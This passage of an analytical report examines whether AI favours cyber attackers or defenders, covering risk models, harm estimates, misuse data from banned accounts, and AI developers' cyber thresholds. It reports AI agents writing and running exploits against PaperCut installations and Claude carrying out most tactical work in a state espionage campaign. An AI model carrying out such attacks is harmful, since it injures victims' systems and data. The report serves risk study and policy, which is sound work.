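A few flaws will stay unpatched for an unusually long time. These get exponentially rarer with age, but the number of attackers on each one grows exponentially. If the number of attackers grows faster than the number of unpatched flaws falls, these few old flaws make the average number of attacks per flaw infinite, even though a typical flaw may attract only a handful. Discovery and patching must both be fast enough to prevent this.

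The paper then doubles the speed of both sides. In the table below, the first two columns of results come from the paper, and the third applies the paper's formula to one further change.

| Rate | Baseline | Both sides doubled | Attackers also finish twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attackers per active attacker | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Attackers finishing and leaving | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
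| Attacker growth | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Defender's discovery | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spare patching capacity | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | Infinite | About 7 |

Doubling everyone's speed appears to make a manageable problem hopeless because the paper doubles the rate at which attackers arrive but not the speed at which they finish and leave. Attacker growth therefore rises almost fourfold, while the defender's discovery rate only doubles. If AI also halves the time an attack takes, the defender ends up much better off than at the start. The example proves that equal improvements needn't cancel out, but it can't show which side gains.

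The number of exploits can't be infinite, because attackers run out of victims. A security expert on the panel for Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* sees this happen with ransomware. When a cheap new exploit appears, gangs scan the internet and hit every vulnerable organisation, and the spike in attacks ends within a couple of weeks. A second version of Cosandal and colleagues' model fits this better, because interest in a flaw fades with time and the expected number of exploits stays finite.

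The model's patching queue is also easier for defenders to manage than curl's. In the model, faster discovery never makes the queue longer, because in the long run flaws enter it only as fast as programmers create them. But AI systems are now uncovering many years' worth of old flaws within months. In those conditions, a defender who doubles its discovery rate can easily find flaws faster than people can patch them.

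### Does an attacker need only one path?

People often say that an attacker has to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026), from an industry group, turns this into a formula. An attacker can take many paths to a goal, and each path has several layers of defence. If b is the chance of getting past a layer, then

$$\Pr(\text{breach}) = 1 - \prod_{\text{paths}}\left(1 - \prod_{\text{layers}} b\right)$$

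An attacker has a 0.1% chance of getting through a path protected by three layers that each stop 90% of attempts. With 100 such paths, the chance that at least one works is 9.5%. If AI doubled the attacker's chance of getting past each layer, from 10% to 20%, that figure would rise to 55%. Adding a fourth layer that also stops 80% of attempts to every path would lower it to 15%, while closing 90 of the 100 paths would lower it to 8%. The Alliance favours closing paths, for example by cutting the connections between office laptops and the customer database.

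The formula exaggerates the attacker's advantage in two ways. First, it assumes the attacker can try all 100 paths without risk of being caught. If each attempt in the original example also had a 10% chance of getting the attacker detected and permanently shut out, the chance of a breach would fall from 9.5% to about 1%. Although the attacker needs only one path to work, the defender may be able to stop the attack by detecting any one of the earlier attempts.

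It also treats the paths as independent. If all 100 passed through one login check that stopped 90% of attackers outright, the chance of a breach could never exceed 10%, however many paths there were. The Alliance concedes that real paths share defences and that this can also help attackers, since one stolen administrator's password can open many paths at once. It compares its model to the Drake equation, which estimates how many alien civilisations exist by multiplying unknown quantities together. The formula is useful for seeing which changes matter, but its percentages are made up.

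The saying is closer to the truth for an attacker who doesn't care which company they attack. Among 10,000 companies, at least one will nearly always have a weak path, and the others can't do much about it.

### The case that attackers gain

Cheaper bug finding could let attackers pursue many more targets. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that most organisations have relied on "attacker scarcity". A software company with 50 employees rarely faces an expert intruder, even if its defences are poor, because the few experts have more valuable targets. If a model can do the expert's work, the company loses that protection.

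*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers can profit from a model even if it usually fails. An attempt is worth making if the chance of success times the gain is more than the cost. If each attempt costs $5 and each victim brings in $10,000, an attacker breaks even by succeeding once in 2,000 attempts. With a success rate of 1%, attacking 10,000 targets would cost $50,000 and bring in $1 million.

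Obscure software becomes worth attacking for a similar reason. Suppose a program has only 20 users, a criminal can make $1,000 from each, and an exploit takes $50,000 of expert labour. The criminal would lose $30,000 by paying for the exploit, but would make $18,000 if a model could write it for $2,000. Zhuo and colleagues expect attackers to target the many niche and poorly maintained systems, and then use them to break into better-defended ones.

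Many of the likely victims are what *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to follow standard advice. Better defensive tools won't help them much if nobody there has time to use them.

Both arguments come from people with a stake in them. Irregular sells tests of models' hacking abilities, and Zhuo and colleagues want researchers to build hacking agents for defensive use. But the economics are sound as long as an attacker loses only the money spent on each failed attempt. A low success rate does hurt the attacker if a failed attack exposes the technique. An attacker who knows of a secret flaw would be foolish to try exploiting it at 10,000 companies, since one alert victim could get it fixed everywhere. The argument therefore works best for flaws that are already public or that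 exist in only one victim's software.

Zhuo and colleagues consider the objection that criminals may avoid AI agents because real attacks require stealth and reliability. They reply that phishing kits were also unreliable at first, and criminals adopted them anyway. Irregular accepts that each extra layer of defence reduces the attacker's return on further effort.

### The case that defenders gain

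Defenders can search a program before attackers ever see it. In the earlier example, a fixed 30-day delay after discovery hurt the defender more as both sides got faster. A fixed 30 days of searching before release helps the defender more as both sides get faster. If the defender's daily discovery rate is 0.02, 55% of flaws remain at release, compared with only about 0.25% at a rate of 0.2. When the example includes both the search before release and the delay after discovery, the chance that a given flaw ships and an attacker finds it before the fix falls from 28% to 0.2% as both sides speed up.

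That is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the defender's model could eventually find every flaw. If the model can't recognise 5% of them, those 5% will ship however long it searches, and attackers may find them a year later with a better model. Still, any developer who can afford the search can gain a large advantage over attackers in new code.

A defender who patches a flaw also denies it to attackers forever, as the security expert Bruce Schneier points out in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*. Majumdar and Chavan prove that a defender will eventually remove every weakness in a system that doesn't change, provided that each remaining weakness has at least a fixed chance of being found in every round of testing, and that all repairs work and last. With 1,000 weaknesses and a 5% chance per round, 231 rounds would be enough to be 99% sure of removing them all.

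Fixing whole families of flaws, as Mozilla did when it froze Firefox's prototypes, is much faster than fixing flaws one at a time. Suppose each search turns up one of 1,000 flaws at random, including ones already fixed. Finding them all takes about 7,500 searches on average. If the flaws belong to 50 families of 20 and each repair fixes a whole family, the average falls to about 225.

Defenders also have a financial advantage. Golden Gate Institute reckons that the world spends considerably more on defence than on attack, so tools that search systematically should help defenders more. Attackers can make up for this by concentrating on weak spots.

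This applies best to maintained software. Many devices, such as cameras and industrial controllers, run old code that has no security team behind it, and some can't be patched at all. Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on these devices if defenders can find their flaws but can't reliably fix them. He also doubts that models will patch flaws as easily as they find them, because patching requires more testing and a broader understanding of the program.

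### Which defenders?

The gains will therefore go to some defenders much sooner than others. The Cloud Security Alliance says that companies that write and update their own software, such as Mozilla, benefit most, along with large cloud providers, whose fixes protect many customers at once. For a hospital or factory that runs other people's software, the main benefit is learning about flaws sooner. Volunteer maintainers can fix their code but often can't keep up with the reports.

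The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid review by American experts, predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term and possibly defenders later. According to the review, AI easily speeds up attackers' work, such as looking for flaws, writing exploits and deceiving people. It is harder to speed up defenders' work, which includes checking alerts, coordinating several teams and installing patches without breaking anything. In the longer run, defenders may benefit if they use AI to continuously examine and repair their own systems, which they can know far better than any outsider.

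This is expert judgement, and the review makes no formal findings. But the reasoning is convincing and shows what could change the outcome. Paul England, a co-author of the review, says in Galvin (2026), *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, that the main task is to shorten the time between the two periods.

Other reviews are less sure that attackers have the advantage. In September 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview, the think tank CNAS (2025) judged that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, though it warned that this might not last. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists nine arguments for each side and concludes that the subject is too varied for a single answer.

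### What else holds attackers back?

Cheaper bug finding matters less to attackers who have easier ways in. In an example from the Cloud Security Alliance, an attacker who wants a company's customer data can either exploit a flaw in the database or trick a developer into giving up a password. The example's invented odds of success are one in a billion for the first path and about one in 2,200 for the second. If AI gave the attacker a perfect exploit for the database, two other layers of defence would remain, and the odds for that path would improve to one in a million. Tricking the developer would still be about 450 times as likely to work.

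If defenders fixed most of their software, attackers would rely even more on targeting people. Schneier predicts a shift towards stolen passwords and social engineering, which AI-generated voices and videos are already making easier. So successful attacks wouldn't fall as much as the number of exploitable flaws.

One of Golden Gate Institute's panellists says that government hackers are usually limited more by intelligence about the target than by technical skill, and that they can already attack infrastructure cheaply without AI. They also have reasons to hold back. Using a secret flaw risks exposing it, and a country that attacks another's power grid may have its own attacked in return. Criminals face milder pressure to hold back. For example, one ransomware gang apologised after a partner attacked a children's hospital.

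AI could weaken some of these limits. A zero-day that costs a few thousand dollars is easier to risk than one that took a team six months to find. Small states and new criminal groups may also worry less about retaliation than the attackers who have these abilities now.

### What do recorded attacks show?

Attackers already have far more flaws than they use. Empirical Security's figures for EPSS imply that attackers tried to exploit only about 4% of published flaws in a month. Verizon's survey found that many of the flaws they do use stay unpatched for a long time. A criminal who will take any victim can therefore manage without new flaws. New ones matter more to an attacker whose chosen target patches quickly.

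AI may still help ordinary criminals despite these figures, because turning a known flaw into a working attack has also taken skill. In 2026, according to an SC Media report that Cosandal and colleagues cite, an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to write, test and run exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software from PaperCut, which makes print-management software. The attacker took control of the first real machine in under four hours and went on to compromise at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

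The attackers didn't have to discover a flaw for that campaign. AI appears to have shortened the time between disclosure and attack. If a company takes weeks to install a patch, its only defence against an exploit that is ready in four hours is to keep the vulnerable machine off the internet. We can't tell from a single campaign how common such attacks are, or how much slower this one would have been with human programmers and ordinary tools.

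### The missing numbers

None of the three models uses measured values for the quantities that determine its result. Majumdar and Chavan call their values illustrative, Cosandal and colleagues chose theirs to demonstrate the mathematics, and the Cloud Security Alliance doubts that anyone could cleanly measure the variables in its model, even in principle. The National Academies also found no widely accepted way to evaluate or track what AI systems can do for attackers and defenders.

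The delay before a fix is in place is the best documented of these quantities, thanks to surveys like Verizon's. The speed at which attackers converge on a new flaw should be measurable from the sensors that supply EPSS with data, at least for attacks the sensors detect. Attackers' discovery rates are much harder to observe, because criminals have good reason to keep the flaws they find secret. The chance that a failed attempt exposes the attacker is similarly hard to observe, because victims know only about the attempts they notice.

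Calling this a race also assumes that both sides are looking for the same flaw. If a program has 10,000 flaws and each side finds a different 50, the defender's patches take almost nothing away from the attacker. If the program has only 60 flaws and each side finds 50, the defender's patches will fix most of the flaws the attacker found. Willy Tarreau's argument against embargoes implies a large overlap, at least for the easier flaws.

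Researchers could estimate the overlap without data on criminals by having two teams search the same program separately. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second. If one team finds 40 flaws, the other finds 50, and 20 are on both lists, the program has about 100 flaws that such searches can find (40 × 50 ÷ 20). Together the teams have found 70, so about 30 are left for an attacker with similar tools. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones.

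## How can test results be turned into an estimate of harm?

To decide how widely to release a model, developers and governments need to know how much damage people would do with it. Test scores measure only what the model can do in a laboratory. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites only a few publications that offer a method for estimating damage from those scores.

### The chain from a score to a loss

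The damage depends on how many attackers can use the model, how many attacks each attempts, how often they get in, how often defenders stop them before they do harm, and what each success costs the victim. Multiplying these gives an expected yearly loss:

$$\text{Loss} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts each} \times \Pr(\text{gets in}) \times \Pr(\text{not stopped}) \times \text{cost per success}$$

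Suppose criminals use one well-known flaw to break into small companies and hold their files to ransom. All the numbers here are invented:

| | Without AI | AI adds attempts | AI also adds skill | Defenders improve too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Attempts each per year | 50 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of getting in | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Chance that nobody stops them | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
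| Cost per success | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $10 million | $60 million | $90 million | $18 million |

The flaw has the same severity score in every column, and each victim loses the same amount. Volume alone raises the total loss sixfold, and a modest gain in skill brings the increase to ninefold because the gains multiply (1.5 × 4 × 1.5). A test of the model's hacking ability mostly helps estimate the chance of getting in. It can't be used to predict whether the loss will be $90 million or $18 million, since that depends on the defenders.

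*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a similar case, in which criminals use AI to collect email addresses, generate malware and write phishing messages. Each step takes less time and expertise, so attacks become more frequent and more successful.

Errors in the five numbers also multiply. If each number could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors were independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of about 4.7. The harm estimated at $90 million could then be anywhere from about $19 million to $420 million.

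### Phishing as a Bayesian network

Multiplying a single chain of factors is awkward when one factor affects several others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which other industries already use to estimate the risk of rare accidents such as ship collisions.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows. Each node has a few possible states. For example, the quality of a phishing email might be "expert" or "ordinary". An arrow from one node to another means that the state of the first changes the odds for the second, and a table of conditional probabilities gives the size of the change. New evidence about one node changes the odds for all the others, which can be recalculated using the rules of probability.

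Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrate the method with phishing. Some nodes in their network describe the attacker, such as how well the AI writes, and others describe the defender, such as how well email filters work. The final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

A network with only three nodes is enough to show the calculation. Suppose 30% of phishing emails are of expert quality, and the company's filter lets through 40% of those but only 20% of ordinary ones. For the chance that an employee clicks on an email that gets through, we can borrow results that Jackson and colleagues cite from a 2024 experiment: 54% for fully automated AI phishing, which matched human experts, and 12% for traditional phishing. Then

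$$\Pr(\text{click}) = 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.54 + 0.7 \times 0.2 \times 0.12 \approx 8\%$$

Suppose a test shows that a widely available model reliably writes expert-quality emails, and we raise the share of such emails from 30% to 90%. The chance of a click rises to about 20%. If the company then installs a filter that lets through only 5% of the expert emails, the chance falls to under 3%, which is lower than before the model came out.

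The network can also estimate the likely cause of an outcome. In the original version, if an employee has clicked, there is a 79% chance that the email was of expert quality. The same method can show which weakness causes most of the losses.

Different kinds of evidence inform different nodes. Capability tests help estimate how well the AI writes. Red-team exercises, in which people try to defeat a system, help estimate how often filters and safeguards fail. Reports on criminal markets help estimate the number of attackers and the price of their tools.

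The difficult step is getting from the test to the 90%. A high score on a writing test doesn't show what share of criminals will use the model, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities. Data on past attacks can mislead too. An industry group counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, but the count doesn't show how much of the increase AI caused. Companies that sell protection also have a reason to exaggerate the threat.

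### SaferAI's nine scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to fill such networks with numbers. The team, led by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model has four inputs: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.

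One method divides an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and estimates the chance of success at each step. It assumes that the attack works only if every step does, so small improvements at each step can greatly raise the overall chance of success. If an attack has eight steps and each works 80% of the time, the attack works 17% of the time. If AI raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the attack works 43% of the time.

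The team first estimated losses if AI gave attackers no real help, using past incidents and having an expert review each model. They then asked how the inputs would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty on Cybench (competition challenges) or BountyBench (real flaws from bug bounty programmes).

Nine cybersecurity experts answered these questions for one scenario, in which a moderately capable criminal group attacks a small company with ransomware. They gave a range for each input, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. To cover more scenarios, the team had language models stand in for experts. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the ranges and combined them to produce a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

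In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of the time raised the expected loss. A system that could reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks would raise it significantly further. None of the four inputs accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI didn't consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. Their disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable models. The language models' probability estimates were similar to the experts', but the models often predicted smaller increases in the quantities and were more confident. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

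The results are also dated. When the team did its work, the best model it cites solved about 60% of Cybench. Models now solve nearly all of it, so any input based on Cybench is already at the top of its scale and would be the same for every new model. The team also had no suitable benchmark for social engineering and used hacking tasks instead, although skill at breaking encryption is weak evidence of skill at deceiving an accountant. Finally, the risk models assume that attackers have full use of the AI's abilities, so they estimate the risk without safeguards.

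### Putting a price on public release

Who has access to a model can matter as much as what the model can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) includes access in its estimate of harm. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. It multiplies the result by an "exposure" factor, which is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's online service, is lower if only vetted customers can, and may be higher if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

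Better bug finding enters this model through the attacker's first step. An attacker can get in by phishing or by exploiting a flaw, so

$$\Pr(\text{initial access}) = 1 - (1 - p_{\text{phishing}})(1 - p_{\text{flaw}})$$

If phishing works 30% of the time and exploiting a flaw works 10% of the time, an attacker who tries both gets in 37% of the time. If AI raises the chance of exploiting a flaw to 40%, the attacker gets in 58% of the time. That is only about 1.6 times as often, even though exploitation works four times as often, because phishing already worked fairly well.

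Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. In their main calculation, a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview increases the number of attacks and raises the success rate of less advanced attackers. The damage per successful attack stays the same, as in the ransomware example.

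Anterola and colleagues calculate that keeping the additional harm below $1 billion a year would require cutting exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Dividing $1 billion by 1.5% gives the implied harm of a public release, about $67 billion a year. This estimate falls to about $13 billion if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, and rises to about $133 billion if it costs $1 trillion. They conclude that the additional harm from public access would exceed the $1 billion limit anywhere in that range.

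The $1 billion threshold comes from a California law, SB-53, which applies it to a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of attacks. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, which makes a large difference. An extra 670,000 ransomware attacks at $100,000 each would cost $67 billion in total, but none would come close to the threshold.

The prediction would also be hard to check afterwards. An extra $67 billion is a 13% increase on $500 billion, and the estimate of the total has a tenfold range. Repeating the same survey every year might reveal a trend, but wouldn't show how much of it came from AI.

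### When guesses decide the answer

One objection to all these models is that experts' guesses can determine the result. Jackson and colleagues suggest counting each guess as a certain number of real observations. Suppose an expert thinks a filter will miss 40% of AI-written emails, and we count this as 20 observations. If a field trial then finds that the filter misses 60 emails out of 100, the combined estimate is 57% ((8 + 60) ÷ 120), which mostly reflects the trial. If the trial has only five emails and the filter misses four, the combined estimate is 48%, because the guess still makes up four-fifths of the evidence.

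Risk models for AI-enabled attacks are usually in the second position. Anterola and colleagues describe the success rates, attack volumes and exposure factors they use as illustrative. Using language models in place of experts makes estimates cheaper but adds no observations, and the language models' greater confidence doesn't show that they are more accurate.

Murray and colleagues reply that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree, which they can't do with a label such as "high risk". They also point out that developers' current approach, in which certain test results trigger certain safeguards, doesn't measure risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient.

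This is a good argument for building the models, since the experts' disagreement about the number of attackers, for instance, shows where better data would help most. It is a weaker argument for using the totals to set a legal limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns against settling too early on simplified risk scores, because a single kind of risk can involve many interacting scenarios.

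Experiments could replace some of the guesses. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes controlled trials in which some people attempt a hacking task with an AI system and others use only ordinary tools such as search engines. The difference between the groups' results measures uplift directly. However, these trials can't measure how many people would want to commit the crime, and the number of attackers was one of the inputs SaferAI's experts disagreed about most.

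Anterola and colleagues propose a rule that does not rely on their dollar figure. They would require stronger safeguards once a model completes The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, with a budget of 100 million tokens and a fixed harness. The lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate must also be above zero, so that one lucky run does not trigger the rule.

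Requiring the lower end of the interval to be above zero doesn't prevent one lucky run from triggering the rule. With the type of interval used, any success puts the lower end above zero, and one success in ten runs puts it at about 0.25%. A threshold of 5% would require at least three successes in ten. The rule can also miss a capable model, since one with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten runs about 60% of the time.

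### What 832 banned accounts show

AI developers can see some of the misuse that risk modellers have to guess at. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's staff analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's requests to Claude with the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK.

Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

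The risk score adds up three things: how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The loss formulas multiply their inputs, so a zero anywhere makes the result zero. A formula that multiplied by observed damage would give a zero to someone who has built working malware but has no known victim. Anthropic adds because it wants its investigators to notice that person. This is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate, but Guru and colleagues say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed, so they can't be used directly to estimate losses.

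The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The 832 accounts aren't a random sample of those Anthropic banned, because the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to identify techniques. The study also leaves out attackers who escaped notice or used another company's model. It is better evidence of what detected attackers use AI for than of how many attackers there are.

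It also shows why counting techniques is a poor way to judge danger. One group got the maximum score of 100 for a spying campaign that broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many. The difference was that the group had built a harness to let Claude carry out many stages of the attack by itself. According to Anthropic's investigation, which Jackson and colleagues cite, the AI did 80–90% of the campaign's tactical work.

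### What triggers developers' safeguards?

Most large AI developers have published thresholds at which they will test a model further, restrict it or add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes four kinds. A compute threshold depends on how much computation was used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A risk threshold sets a limit on the likelihood or severity of harm, which is what people care about but is hard to estimate. A capability threshold, the most common kind, depends on what the model can do. An outcome threshold depends on whether the model would make a particular harmful event possible.

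The Forum finds that its members mostly agree on two concerns, namely a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and one that carries out whole attacks without human help. Their wording still differs a great deal. The table covers seven developers. Except for Anthropic's, the descriptions follow texts that Jackson and colleagues and the Forum compiled in early 2026:

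| Developer and level | What the model would have to do | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Autonomy and scale |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Autonomy |
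| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add harm "at severe scale" | Uplift and severity |
| Microsoft, Critical | Help a low-skilled person exploit major flaws, or help well-resourced experts attack hardened targets in new ways | Uplift |
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Uplift and autonomy |
| Meta | Make one of three outcomes possible, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected company network | Outcome and autonomy |
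| Magic | Cut an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days at least tenfold, among other tests | Cost and uplift |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold since February 2026 | None |

Anthropic's previous policy had a category for models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, but it left the exact threshold undecided. Anterola and colleagues report that version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the category. Anthropic still has safeguards without a threshold, since it tests for hacking ability and restricted Mythos 5 to trusted organisations. But outsiders have no published standard for judging when Anthropic should add or remove those safeguards.

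OpenAI and Google DeepMind could reach different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a model can automate attacks on reasonably hardened companies, but criminals already have other tools that do this equally well. The model would meet the first part of OpenAI's High description, but it might not meet Google DeepMind's description, which is based on how much additional harm the model would cause compared with a world without generative AI.

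Both descriptions leave a lot to judgement. Jackson and colleagues criticise words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and the Forum agrees that developers need a shared definition of significant uplift. Jackson and colleagues also worry that thresholds focus on spectacular new abilities and overlook gradual improvements in ordinary crime. Anthropic's account bans give some support to this concern, since most of the banned users wanted help with malware and few used Claude inside a victim's network.

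According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra became the first model the company classified as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. A model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical without being able to break into every system, because the definition requires success against "many" hardened systems. Astra solved none of the "elite" challenges in Irregular's tests.

The classification doesn't estimate harm either. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In Anterola and colleagues' model, this lowers exposure and therefore expected harm, by an amount that depends on how well OpenAI keeps everyone else out. The Critical label would be the same however many people could use those abilities.

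### Do any thresholds count search costs or defenders' capacity?

OpenAI's Critical level sets no limit on what an exploit can cost to produce. A model could qualify whether each zero-day exploit took $100 or $10 million of computing, although few criminals could afford $10 million.

Magic, a developer of AI coding tools, comes closest to counting the cost of finding vulnerabilities. Its threshold applies if a model cuts the cost of discovering new zero-days at least tenfold for a malicious expert. Testers could in principle check this by comparing costs per success. Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a large total change, as it can with jailbreak ratings. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models with what people can do without AI.

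Meta's scenarios also refer to cost. They describe a model that automates attacks, or finds flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more, either quickly or for much less than such services cost on the black market. An early draft of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model might count as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on important hacking tasks, but the later version left out this rough measure of efficiency.

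Defenders' capacity gets less attention. The Forum notes that some developers consider how a model would help defenders when they assess its risk. It also leaves open how to treat uplift that is small for each attacker but large in total because it creates more new attackers than defenders can handle. The sample threshold Jackson and colleagues give for their own method is whether attackers' new methods outpace defenders' ability to block attacks and recover from them.

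None of the thresholds in the table includes the number of valid reports a model would generate or the hours maintainers would need to deal with them. Only Meta's compares the model's speed with the defenders'. One of its three outcomes is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them". Mozilla can fix a wave of bugs much faster than curl's small team can, so the same model could cross Meta's threshold for curl but not for Firefox.
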